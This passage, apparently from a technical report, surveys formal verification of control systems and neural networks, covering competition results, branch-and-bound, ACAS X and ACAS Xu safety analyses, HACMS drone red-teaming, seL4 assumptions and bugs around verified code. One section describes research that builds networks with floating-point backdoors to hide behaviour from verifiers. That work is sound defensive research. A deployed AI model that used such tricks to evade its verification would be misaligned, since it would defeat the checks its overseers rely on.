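Automatic tools also need expert work, though of a different kind. Most of the nonlinear tools in ARCH-COMP have many settings, which their developers adjust for each problem. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2025) records that JuliaReach took 3,810 seconds on the hardest version of the chemical reaction. A year later it took 217 seconds, which its developers attribute to better settings. An ordinary engineer would probably get times closer to the slower one.

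Proofs also need maintenance. In 2025, KeYmaera X proved in 27 seconds that the car in the traffic problem stays within its steering and acceleration limits. In 2026 it had no valid result, because a move to a new version of its programming language had introduced a bug. The proof still ran to the end, but it then failed the tool's check that the proved statement was identical to the original one.

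### When a simpler model is less accurate

The usual response to all three obstacles is to simplify the model. In *Safety Verification utilizing Model-based Development for Safety Critical Cyber-Physical Systems*, Ishigooka, Saissi and colleagues (2016) started from detailed models of car brakes that engineers already used for simulation. In these models, the force from the brake fluid and the piston force depend on each other, so a numerical solver has to find matching values at every step. Including that solver made verification impractical, so the team replaced the equations with approximations that did not need it. They also replaced complicated components with simpler ones.

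The team still found a complex failure in a real brake control system using the simplified model. This is good evidence that simplification can help to find faults, because engineers can check any fault they find against the detailed model or the real brake. It is weaker evidence that simplification can support a proof of safety, because a search that found nothing might have missed a fault in the behaviour that the team had removed.

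A tool's limits can also change the model in ways that the result doesn't make obvious. In the traffic problem of 2026, the disturbances acting on the car could vary at any time. JuliaReach was the fastest of the three successful tools, at 32 seconds, but it cannot represent disturbances that vary, so its developers treated them as unknown constants. The results table lists "Yes" for all three tools, but JuliaReach's result doesn't cover a gust that pushes the car left and then right.

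Whether an approximation is safe depends on what the engineer wants to prove. With 10 points along each side of the heated block, the model of Bak and colleagues gives a peak temperature of 0.0297 at the centre, on a scale where the heated region starts at about 1. With 1,000 points along each side, the peak is 0.0088, less than a third of the coarse model's figure. If the centre must stay below 0.04, this error is harmless, because the coarse model overstates the danger. But if the centre must reach at least 0.02, for example to cure an adhesive, an engineer could use the coarse model to prove that it does when it actually stays too cool.

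Widening the coarse model to allow any peak from 0.0088 to 0.0297 would prevent the false proof. But the widened model couldn't be used to prove that the centre stays below 0.02, even though it does in the detailed model.

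## What changes when part of the system is a neural network?

The controllers in the earlier examples follow rules that an engineer wrote, such as the test for a safe stopping distance, and a proof can use those rules directly. A training program instead produces a neural network's behavior by adjusting thousands or millions of numbers, called parameters, until the network gives good answers on a set of examples. A trained network is still a fixed mathematical function, so engineers can prove things about it. But to prove that a network interprets camera images correctly, they would need a mathematical definition of a correct interpretation, and nobody knows how to write one.

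### Bounds and case splits

A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant and applies an activation function to the result. One widely used activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. A unit is active if its sum, including the constant, is positive, and inactive otherwise.

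If a verifier knew which units were active, the whole network would reduce to a linear function, and its largest value over a range of inputs would be easy to find. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers therefore try to settle many combinations at once. Take a network with two units,

y = ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(a − b),

where a and b are between −1 and 1, and suppose the task is to prove that y never exceeds 2.5. Each sum is between −2 and 2, so each unit gives at most 2. This shows only that y is at most 4.

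Linear bounds do better because they keep track of the inputs that the units share. For z between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) is never above the straight line (z + 2)/2. Therefore

y ≤ (a + b + 2)/2 + (a − b + 2)/2 = a + 2 ≤ 3.

The b cancels because it can't raise both units at once. The bound is still too high, so the verifier splits the problem into cases:

- If the first unit is inactive, y is at most (a − b + 2)/2, which is at most 2.
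- If both units are active, y = 2a, which is at most 2.
- If only the first is active, y = a + b, which is at most 2.

The proof needed three cases instead of four because the bound settled the first case without a split on the second unit. This method, called branch-and-bound, splits a case only when the bounds are too loose to settle it.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett et al., 2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly, and a fast algorithm for one such problem would give fast algorithms for all of them. Verification is this hard because networks can encode logic puzzles. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are each 0 or 1, then ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂) is 1 when the condition "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃" fails, and 0 when it is met. A network that adds up a hundred such units can output 0 only if some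 choice of inputs meets all hundred conditions. (Extra units can rule out fractional inputs.) A verifier that could quickly determine whether any given network can output 0 would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly.

Like undecidability, this result concerns the worst case, and particular networks may be much easier. The Reluplex program first tries to repair any unit whose values don't match, and splits on that unit only after five repairs. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough for the bounds to settle the rest. In a test of eight simple questions about networks with 300 units, Reluplex answered all eight, while four general-purpose logic solvers answered at most two each within four hours.

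### What verifiers could do in 2026

Developers compare their verifiers in a yearly competition, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, computes linear bounds and runs branch-and-bound on graphics processors. It answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%. The share falls to 91% without the 1,080 questions about tiny networks for classifying sentences. The runner-up, Vibecheck, answered 3,108, and none of its answers were marked as incorrect. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

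The table shows the winner's results on seven of the 24 problem sets in the main track. A property is refuted if the tool found a counterexample to it.

| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Images, small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
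| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Images in 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Images in 200 categories | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Images, VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The tool proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, some of which allow only a single pixel to change, but left 77 questions open for transformers less than a thousandth of that size. For the traffic signs, it proved nothing, and every answer it gave was an altered image that the network misread. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions. But the people who set these questions had removed most of those with counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly reported a proof would probably go undetected.

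The shares also don't show how often verification works on ordinary images, because many of the people who set the questions removed the easy cases. A better indication comes from a set of 60,000 questions about six image networks that were specially trained to make proofs easier. α,β-CROWN failed to settle 5% of these questions within 1,000 seconds each. One of the networks classified 84% of its test images correctly, and for 66% of the images the verifier could also prove that changing each colour value by up to 2/255 of its range would not alter the answer. When the same design was trained and tested for changes of up to 8/255, these figures fell to 57% and 35%. A faster verifier would not help much here, because α,β-CROWN left only about 1% of the questions undecided.

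### The ACAS Xu prototype

The collision avoidance networks in the table have been a standard test since 2017. Their history shows that a property of a network may reveal little about the machine. ACAS Xu is the version of the collision avoidance system ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. It advises an aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or reports "clear of conflict". The original design used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was large for certified aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores each of the five possible pieces of advice.

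Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of an early prototype. For example, they proved for 42 of the networks that the advice is never "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an aircraft directly ahead. Checking another property took over four and a half days of computing for 41 networks, and the program ran out of time on the other four. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 questions about these networks, with a limit of 116 seconds each.

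Each of these properties concerns a single run of a single network. But the networks run every second, and each piece of advice changes the aircraft's course and therefore the next inputs. For example, a network could satisfy the property of always advising a turn when another aircraft approaches from directly ahead, yet alternate between left and right every second, so that the aircraft flew almost straight towards the other one. The turn could also come too late or go the wrong way. The assume-guarantee proofs for the brake avoided this problem because each part's guarantee was exactly what the next part's proof needed. Katz and colleagues chose their properties to detect unnecessary turns and inconsistent advice, not as steps in a proof that aircraft never collide.

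In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022), Bak and Tran analysed the networks together with the motion of the aircraft. They assumed the most favourable conditions, in which the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed all advice instantly and exactly, and the other aircraft flew straight at a constant speed. They counted it as a collision if the two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally at the same altitude, known in aviation as a near mid-air collision.

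Bak and Tran started from every possible collision and worked backwards one second at a time, looking for a path from an encounter that began outside the system's range of 60,760 feet (18.5 km). They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid and ran the networks on the rounded values, which avoided reasoning about the inside of the networks. This divided the possible collisions into 1,267,200 groups. The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and when they replayed such encounters with the original networks and no rounding, the aircraft still collided.

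In one case, the aircraft with ACAS Xu was already moving out of the path of a faster aircraft approaching from behind when the networks turned it back into that path. In another, the advice switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the other aircraft passed from −180° to 180°. These angles describe the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

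Random testing could easily have missed many such cases. In 1.5 million simulated encounters at a constant altitude difference of zero, 17 ended in a collision on average. When the altitude difference was changing, the average was 0.07, so finding one collision would take about 21 million simulations.

Bak and Tran also proved that the system with rounded inputs was safe over a narrower range of speeds, between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, at least at the one-second intervals they checked. With the original networks, they found a collision at 964 feet per second. Both results assume ideal conditions. Because a real system would also have to cope with noisy sensors and delayed turns, the collision is strong evidence against the prototype, but the proof is only weak evidence for it. The proof also applies only to an aircraft that rounds its inputs, so engineers would have to build the rounding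 into the system.

Several VNN-COMP problems now include the motion of the physical system. One is to show that a network keeps a simulated drone stable, and two tools settled all 80 questions in it, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. To make the problem suitable for verifiers, its designers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a second small network trained to approximate them. The closed loop can then be treated as a single mathematical object, but its drone model approximates equations that are themselves an approximation of the drone.

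### Rounding and the order of addition

Verifiers usually reason about an idealised network that uses exact real numbers. The network on a real computer uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so it rounds after nearly every operation. As a result, the order of additions matters. In the common 64-bit format, 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³, so adding from left to right gives

2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ = 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 = 1.

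Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, and the order, which affects rounding, can depend on the hardware, the software library and even how many images the computer processes at once. Many verifiers also use floating-point numbers and allow for their own rounding errors. This only ensures that their bounds contain the answer the network would give without rounding, so the deployed network's answer can still fall outside them.

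In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity built networks to exploit this gap. They started with a network that reads handwritten digits with 98.11% accuracy and added a few units that detect how the computer is doing its arithmetic. For example, one unit computes

1 + 1 + … + 1 + 2⁵³ − 2⁵³

with 512 ones. Adding from left to right gives 512. If the computer starts with 2⁵³, every 1 disappears in rounding and the result is 0. Szász and colleagues connected these units to a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that makes the network give wrong answers when the result shows a particular precision or order.

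The networks were run in eight configurations, which combined two software libraries, ordinary or graphics processors, and batches of one or ten images. The backdoor that was easiest to trigger reduced accuracy to 0.11% in five of them. On a graphics processor, with either library, that backdoor was active for single images and inactive for batches of ten. A second backdoor worked in one configuration, and the hardest to trigger worked in none.

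The team then used eight verifiers, in ten configurations, to check each network on 100 digits. All ten configurations detected the easiest order-based backdoor, because their bounds happened to include its effect, but six missed the second and all ten missed the hardest. All ten also missed a backdoor that responded to a change between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. The experiment shows that someone who knows how a network will run can hide behaviour from a verifier. Because the team designed these networks to behave differently from their idealised versions, the results don't show that ordinary networks often do so. In an ordinary network, rounding would usually matter only for inputs close to the boundary between two answers.

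Szász and colleagues prove that a simple method of computing bounds is reliable if the deployed network always adds in a fixed order and the verifier uses the same order and precision. Engineers can therefore close much of the gap by controlling the deployed system, although *TAO* (2025) warns that making results exactly reproducible slows computation and takes engineering effort. If the order can vary, a verifier has to cover every possible order, which Szász and colleagues expect to be far harder to compute.

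The same difficulty affected the rules of VNN-COMP. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by a small amount, so one tool could prove a property and another refute it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample can overturn another tool's proof only if it meets the conditions with no tolerance when the organisers run the network on a fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases might still give different results on another system.

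### No formula for a pedestrian

The specification for the car's braking controller was the inequality p ≤ S, meaning that the car's position p never exceeds the obstacle's position S. The corresponding requirement for a camera network is that it reports a pedestrian whenever one is in view. To prove this, an engineer would need a formula that separates every image that contains a pedestrian from every image that doesn't. Nobody has such a formula, which is why engineers train a network instead.

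Researchers therefore usually prove instead that small changes to the pixels of one particular photograph don't change the network's answer. For the small vision transformers in the table, each colour value could change by up to 1/255 of its range. This covers an enormous number of images, but they all look almost identical. If the pedestrian takes one step to the left, many pixels change by much more than this limit, and the proof no longer applies.

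Changes that correspond to physical movement are more relevant, but the proofs cover very small movements. One VNN-COMP problem involves recognising objects indoors with a robot's camera, and the best tools settled 99 of its 100 questions. These questions cover camera movements such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. A robot that rolls forward one centimetre moves a thousand times as far as that shift.

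Another approach adds a network that generates images. In one problem, the generator receives a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier checks that the estimate is close to the original distance. The verified property is then stated in metres instead of pixels, but the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, which excludes low sun on a wet road if the generator has no setting for it.

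Engineers can also leave the camera network out of the proof and assume a limit on its errors. If the measured distance to an obstacle is never more than 2 m too long, a car that needs a gap of 47 m can require a measured gap of 49 m. The proof about braking still holds under this assumption, but someone has to justify the 2 m. Tests can support such a limit statistically, but only for conditions like those tested. The most dangerous errors may not be errors in measured distance, since a pedestrian whom the network misses entirely has no measured distance.

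### A world model that perception builds

Bloomfield and Rushby centre their argument in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024) on this problem. Any system that acts on the world needs a model of the world to predict the effects of its actions. For a simple controller, engineers write a model, such as the equations for a braking car, during design. In a self-driving car, the perception system uses trained neural networks to build much of the model as the car drives, including the layout of the road and the positions of other road users.

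A separate program can check every planned manoeuvre against this world model, and engineers can verify that program by traditional methods. But if the world model omits a cyclist, even a correct checker will approve a manoeuvre that hits the cyclist. Bloomfield and Rushby argue from what they call the dependability perspective, which requires developers to understand almost completely how a critical system works. On this view, nobody can give strong assurance for the world model, because trained networks are opaque and testing covers only a tiny part of what they may encounter. Supporters of the contrasting "trustworthiness" perspective think that suitable training, analysis and testing can justify some confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that both perspectives have merit.

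One remedy they consider is an emergency system that doesn't use the main world model. Automatic emergency braking, which US rules will require on new cars and light trucks by September 2029, can work with a simple sensor such as radar and a model of how the vehicle brakes. Engineers can assure it for narrow conditions, such as forward collisions on highways at less than 80 mph. Koopman and colleagues proposed the same idea for following distances, using small regions of operating conditions. But such a system doesn't address other dangers, and it may brake harshly when a gentler response would be enough, or cause a rear-end collision.

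Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest placing another safety system between the main one and the emergency brake. Suppose the main system identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and plans to drive over it. The emergency system would brake hard at the last moment. The intermediate system, which has its own simpler world model, could treat the object as a possible hazard and change lanes earlier. This system also relies on trained networks, so engineers can't fully assure it. It is meant to make emergency braking rarer, which only requires its mistakes to differ from the main system's. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that it is hard to establish how different the mistakes will be. Two networks trained on similar images, for example, might both fail in fog.

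For the longer term, they favour having the system use its world model to predict what the sensors will report next, instead of working from images to objects. The system would correct the model when a prediction is wrong. They call this predictive processing, after a theory of human perception. A large error, such as one caused by an unpredicted obstacle, would trigger slower and more careful analysis. This would continuously check the world model, but only against what the sensors can detect, so a child behind a parked van would cause no prediction error until the child stepped out.

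Zou (2026) argues in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that good predictions are also not enough for a safety argument. A trained model may learn that collisions are more common when visibility is poor, but engineers also need to know what will happen to a particular car if visibility gets worse, and at what point their safety argument stops applying. Most learned models don't explicitly represent the assumptions and limits of that argument.

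### Verifying the parts around a foundation model

These problems are greater for foundation models, which are very large networks trained on broad collections of text, images or robot actions and then adapted to many tasks. Developers have begun to use them in vehicles and robots. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, by Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (October 2026), proposes a way to assure such machines without verifying the foundation model itself.

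In one design, the foundation model helps turn sensor data into an explicit list of objects, positions and relationships that ordinary software can read, but it doesn't control the machine directly. Engineers verify the parts for which they can write a precise specification, such as the planning rules, the interfaces and a simple backup controller. Tests provide evidence about the rest, and a monitor switches to the backup controller if it detects a violation during operation.

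Along with each label, such as "pedestrian", the network should give the verified software the evidence for the label, the place and time to which it applies, its uncertainty, and the conditions in which such labels are reliable. If those conditions are not met, the network should output "unknown" so that the planner can slow down instead of treating a doubtful label as a fact. A written contract, like those between the pump and the disc in the brake example, states what the network may rely on from its sensors and what the planner may rely on from the network. Because the network will sometimes be wrong, the contract can state probabilities instead of certainties.

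This is a research agenda and not yet a tested system, but it makes the verification task much smaller. Existing tools may be able to verify a planner that works with a list of objects, even if the network that produces the list has billions of parameters. It also gives engineers a specific assumption to test, though that assumption remains unproved. Zheng and colleagues write that perception errors will inevitably get into the list. If the network misses a pedestrian and reports an empty road with high confidence, the car will keep driving even if the report has the correct format and the planner follows every verified rule.

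## Where have proved systems failed, and where have they held up?

A few systems with machine-checked proofs have flown, carried passengers or faced professional attackers. Researchers have also searched proved software for bugs and found some. Nearly all of this evidence is about software, because few projects have proved anything about a machine's motion and then compared the result with a working product.

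### Two aircraft under attack

The US military research agency DARPA ran a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) to find out whether proofs could protect vehicles from hackers. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes the programme's work on two aircraft: a small quadcopter drone and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot.

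Before the researchers changed anything, a red team of professional penetration testers spent six weeks attacking the vehicles, with full access to source code and documents. They connected to the quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. They also broke into the helicopter's software within an hour, according to *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018).

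The researchers then rewrote most of the quadcopter's software and proved three properties of it:

- The software never reads or writes memory outside the areas meant for it, which rules out a large family of attacks.
- It discards every message that is malformed or lacks valid authentication.
- Every authenticated, well-formed message that reaches the quadcopter eventually affects the motors.

The red team failed to break in after another six weeks with full access to the new source code, though it could attack only by radio.

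In the next, harder test, the researchers added a camera program that ran on Linux and had no security proof, and used the proved kernel seL4 to separate it from the critical software. They gave the red team administrator control of the Linux side, as if an attack on it had already succeeded. The red team destroyed the camera program during flight, but the quadcopter flew on normally. The red team also couldn't escape from the Linux side of the helicopter, and the helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in handling. In later flights, the helicopter withstood attacks from an infected maintenance device and from camera software that tried to change its route.

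These results depend on what the attackers could do. The programme assumed that the hardware worked correctly. Radio jamming could still block commands, and anyone with stolen credentials could give orders. Cofer and colleagues deliberately let an authorised user send any command, so a quadcopter that obeys an authenticated order to fly into a wall still satisfies all three properties. On the helicopter, the flight computer still ran a commercial operating system that had not been proved correct, and relied on the seL4 computer to isolate it from the outside world.

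Proof was also only one of the improvements. The original quadcopter accepted unencrypted commands, so encryption and authentication alone would have stopped some of the first attacks. The Linux test is better evidence for the value of proof, because the attackers started inside the system and had to defeat the separation that seL4's proof covers. At the end of the programme, the red team reported no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or isolation failures in the proved components it assessed.

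### A driverless metro line

Line 14 of the Paris metro has run without drivers since it opened in 1998. Engineers at Matra Transport wrote its safety-critical software using the B method. They started from an abstract specification, turned it into a program in small steps, and proved that each step preserved the required properties. The developers reported that neither later tests nor early operation had exposed a bug in the program's about 86,000 lines of code.

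The line also suits this approach unusually well. It runs underground, so its trains avoid the wet leaves that can make open-air railways slippery, and platform-edge doors keep passengers off the track. Its record is good evidence that proof can work for train-control software in surroundings that engineers control, but it gives much less support to a proof about a car on an open road.

### Checking the advice of ACAS X

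The collision avoidance system ACAS X was a harder case, because its designers had not built it with proof in mind. The version for airliners tells pilots to climb, descend or avoid doing either, and the ACAS Xu version also advises turns. ACAS X chooses its advice using a huge table of scores, which a computer optimised to prevent collisions without disturbing pilots too often.

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked with the developers of ACAS X to check a version called run 13 (*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, 2015). They proved which advice was safe in which positions, then compared the system's advice table with those results, rather than trying to prove the whole table safe.

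The ACAS X model makes strong assumptions about both aircraft. It assumes that the sensors are perfect and that the other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed. The aircraft with ACAS X doesn't turn or change its horizontal speed. Its pilot starts to follow advice within five seconds, with a vertical acceleration of at least g/4. If the system strengthens earlier advice, the pilot responds within three seconds, with at least g/3. While reacting, the pilot may accelerate upwards or downwards at up to g/3.

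Suppose the advice is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more and the pilot reacts immediately. If the aircraft's vertical speed is v feet per second, its lowest possible height after t seconds, measured from where it started, is

v·t + a·t²/2,

where a is g/4, until it reaches the advised speed. After that, its lowest possible path is a straight line. The pilot may climb faster, so the aircraft could be anywhere above this path. A near mid-air collision means coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The advice is therefore safe if the other aircraft is more than 100 feet below the lowest path whenever the two are within 500 feet horizontally. Jeannin and colleagues proved such conditions with KeYmaera, including versions that allow for the pilot's delay.

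They then checked all 648.6 billion combinations of position, speed and earlier advice in the table. With a three-second delay, 15.2 billion of them, or 2.3%, were counterexamples, in which the table's advice failed the safety condition although other available advice would have met it. The remaining 97.7% include positions in which no available advice met the condition, so they were not all safe. The 2.3% doesn't measure how often ACAS X gives bad advice in actual encounters, because the table has more entries for close and dangerous positions, and aircraft rarely get into many of the positions it covers.

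*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which one aircraft is climbing at 33 feet per second and another, 600 feet higher, is descending at 25 feet per second. They will meet horizontally in 20 seconds. If neither changes course, the first climbs 660 feet and the second descends 500, so they pass with 560 feet between them. But ACAS X advises the first pilot not to climb. If the pilot immediately levels off at g/4, the first aircraft rises only another 68 feet. The second descends to 100 feet above the first one's starting height, which leaves a gap of 32 feet.

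ACAS X can correct its advice during those 20 seconds, and in the full system doing so resolved many of the counterexamples. When the 2016 analysis allowed for one later correction, the number of counterexamples fell from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on how the pilot behaved. The remaining cases are more worrying because even a correction might come too late.

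The analysis was useful even though it didn't prove the system safe, because the developers changed the design in response. But they had independently found the behaviour in the 32-foot example through simulation. The proof's advantage was that it gave a condition a computer could check at every table entry without simulating every possible flight. Jeannin and colleagues call this check a thorough test of the table rather than a verification, because ACAS X also calculates advice for positions between the entries.

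Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) later pointed out in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* that earlier analyses gave limited guarantees because they severely restricted the other aircraft's manoeuvres. The 2015 model no longer covers the encounter if the other aircraft turns or suddenly levels off.

### Bugs around the proved code

ACAS X was developed before its proof, but systems whose developers wrote the program and its proof together have had bugs too. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In a distributed system, several computers store copies of the same data and have to keep them consistent even when messages go missing or a computer crashes. In more than eight months of searching, the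 team found 16 bugs, none of them in the proved protocols that keep the copies consistent.

Eleven of the bugs arose where the proved code interacted with the rest of the system. For example, Verdi's server crashed when the operating system delivered only part of a network request at first, because its developers had assumed that each request would arrive in one piece. Verdi also erased its old backup before safely writing the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data.

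In another case, the crash happened inside code generated from the proved program. When one computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function that listed the missing requests ran out of memory. The proof covered the list that the function should produce but not the memory it needed.

Three bugs were in the verification tools or the software supplied with them. If IronFleet's prover crashed, the program managing the checks reported success, even if the code being checked was plainly wrong. The prover did crash, because the developers had packaged it with incompatible files.

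The last two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet included code to stop a server from carrying out the same request twice, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the protection by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. In a factory, a command to open a valve by another 10% would open it by 20% if it were carried out twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and didn't consider it a bug, since they had never meant the specification to guarantee this.

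An earlier study of compilers found a similar pattern. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor, and the developers of the C compiler CompCert had proved that its translation preserves a program's meaning. In 2011, Xuejun Yang, John Regehr and colleagues tested 11 compilers with randomly generated programs and found more than 325 bugs. Fonseca and colleagues report that 11 of these were in CompCert. According to Fisher and colleagues, the CompCert bugs were in its front end, which had no proof at the time, and in its model of the hardware. The developers later fixed the front end and proved it correct. Yang's team used about six years of processor time testing CompCert's proved middle stages and found no wrong-code errors, though they found bugs in the middle stages of every other compiler they tested.

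In both studies, the proved parts held up much better than the code and assumptions around them, which narrows where engineers need to look for bugs. Fonseca and colleagues found that the code connecting proved and unproved parts was typically only a few hundred lines long, and the tests they built detected 13 of the 16 bugs. They found no bugs in the connecting code of IronFleet, which had the fewest unproved components.

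Sometimes engineers prove only the design and then write the program by hand. *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, by the testing company Antithesis, describes bugs in programs based on Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements. Raft has a formal specification, but nobody had proved that these programs followed it. Their bugs are therefore not failures of verified code, though a buyer who hears that a product uses "a formally verified protocol" might not notice the difference.

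### When the hardware breaks the assumptions

A program with a complete proof still depends on the physical chip it runs on. *What the Proofs Assume*, published by seL4's developers, lists the assumptions behind the proof of seL4, the kernel that protected the HACMS aircraft. The table summarises them.

| Subject | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Assembly code | About 340 lines of low-level code (on ARM processors) are correct |
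| Hardware | The chip works as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it |
| Hardware management | The routines that manage the processor's caches and address translation work correctly and don't affect the kernel's behaviour |
| Start-up | About 1,200 lines of code put the kernel into a correct starting state |
| Virtual memory | The developers identified every condition needed for the kernel's own memory access to behave normally |
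| Direct memory access | No device, such as a network card, overwrites the kernel by writing to memory itself |
| Side channels | The hardware model includes every way in which information can leak |

The last assumption matters only for the proof that programs can't read one another's secrets, and the seL4 developers acknowledge that it is false. To save time, a processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. If two programs share a cache, one can work out which data the other has been using by timing its own memory requests. Many processors also start running instructions before they know whether they should. If they shouldn't have, they discard the results, but traces can remain in the cache. Researchers have used such traces to recover passwords and encryption keys.

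A program that leaks secrets through a side channel still produces the right answers, so the leak doesn't contradict a proof of correct behaviour. It shows only that the proof doesn't guarantee secrecy. But a leaked secret can affect a physical machine. If attackers obtained the key that authenticates a drone's commands, the proved software would accept commands from them.

Memory disturbance errors undermine the proof more seriously. A memory chip stores each bit as a small electrical charge in closely packed rows of cells. On some chips, reading one row many times in quick succession drains charge from neighbouring rows and flips bits from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. A program restricted to its own memory can therefore change the kernel's data. The kernel's instructions may all be correct, but the proof depends on stored data staying the same until software changes it. Cosmic rays can also flip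 bits, but an attacker can't control where they strike.

Engineers can reduce these risks with error-correcting memory, processors that separate programs more strictly, or a second computer that compares results. The list helps them know where to look, but it has to match their product, because the properties proved for seL4 vary with the processor type and configuration.

### The program on the controller

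Hardware can also behave as its manual describes and still differ from the machine assumed in the proof. *ESBMC-Arduino* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) examines this problem in programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run pumps, valves and conveyor belts. Verification tools for these controllers usually treat whole numbers as unlimited or at least 32 bits long, but many cheap controllers use 16-bit numbers, which go up to only 32,767. If a calculation exceeds that limit, the result wraps around to a wrong and often negative number.

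Suppose a sensor reports the level in a water tank as a number from 0 to 1,023. The program multiplies the reading by 100, divides by 1,023 to get a percentage, and sounds an alarm at 80%. For a reading of 898, the percentage should be 87. On a 16-bit controller, the multiplication gives

898 × 100 = 89,800, which wraps to 89,800 − 65,536 = 24,264.

Dividing by 1,023 gives 23%, so the alarm stays silent. It can never sound, because even the largest signed 16-bit number, 32,767, gives only 32%. A verifier that assumes 32-bit numbers will correctly prove that the alarm works, but the proof doesn't apply to this controller. One test on the real device with a full tank would expose the fault.

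The obvious remedy, telling the verifier to use 16-bit numbers, can produce false alarms. When Dantas and colleagues did this for 123 programs from two public collections, the verifier reported 54 of them as unsafe, and all 54 reports were wrong. In a typical case, a program subtracted 5 from a sensor reading, which would overflow if the reading were −32,764, but a sensor connected in the assumed way cannot produce a negative reading.

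The team then added the range of possible readings, which their tool derived from the program's input addresses and a description of the controller. The table gives the results.

| Verifier's assumptions | Proved safe | Undecided | Reported unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers, any input | 32 | 37 | 54 |
| 16-bit numbers, realistic inputs | 32 | 91 | 0 |

The false alarms disappeared, but all 54 programs moved to "undecided", so the number proved safe didn't change. Another verifier, CBMC, confirmed that the realistic ranges removed the overflow in all 54, though it searched only runs of limited length.

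The study found no real program that had the fault shown in the water-tank example. The team also looked through 341 programs in another collection, and none multiplied by a number of three or more digits. The fault may be rare, at least in public collections, which consist mostly of on/off and timer logic. These collections hardly cover plants that calculate with temperatures, pressures and flows, where the fault may be more common.

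The repair also adds the assumption that every whole-number input is a sensor reading between 0 and 1,023. If an input came from another computer over a network, it could fall outside that range, and the proof would not cover it. Dantas and colleagues did not run the programs on physical controllers, so they have not yet tested their description of the hardware against the hardware itself.

### How strong is this evidence?

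The record covers few systems, and people with an interest in the outcome wrote much of it. The three managers of HACMS wrote the overview of its results, and the companies and laboratories that did the work wrote the technical account. In 2023 DARPA named HACMS the most impactful of its programmes from ten years earlier, according to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*, a page by one of the groups that took part. The red team's attacks make this evidence stronger than a developer's own tests, but six weeks without a break-in doesn't show that a longer attack would fail. Projects that abandon a proof probably publish less often, which would make the published record look better than the full one.

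Apart from the proof, the proved parts also differ from ordinary software in their size and development. They are small, and skilled developers wrote them slowly, often leaving out features that would have been hard to verify. CompCert, for instance, optimises programs less than its competitors do, which leaves fewer places for bugs. Fisher and colleagues recommend writing code and proof together and proving only the parts that matter most for security. This is sensible engineering, but it makes it hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from the proof and how much from the redesign.

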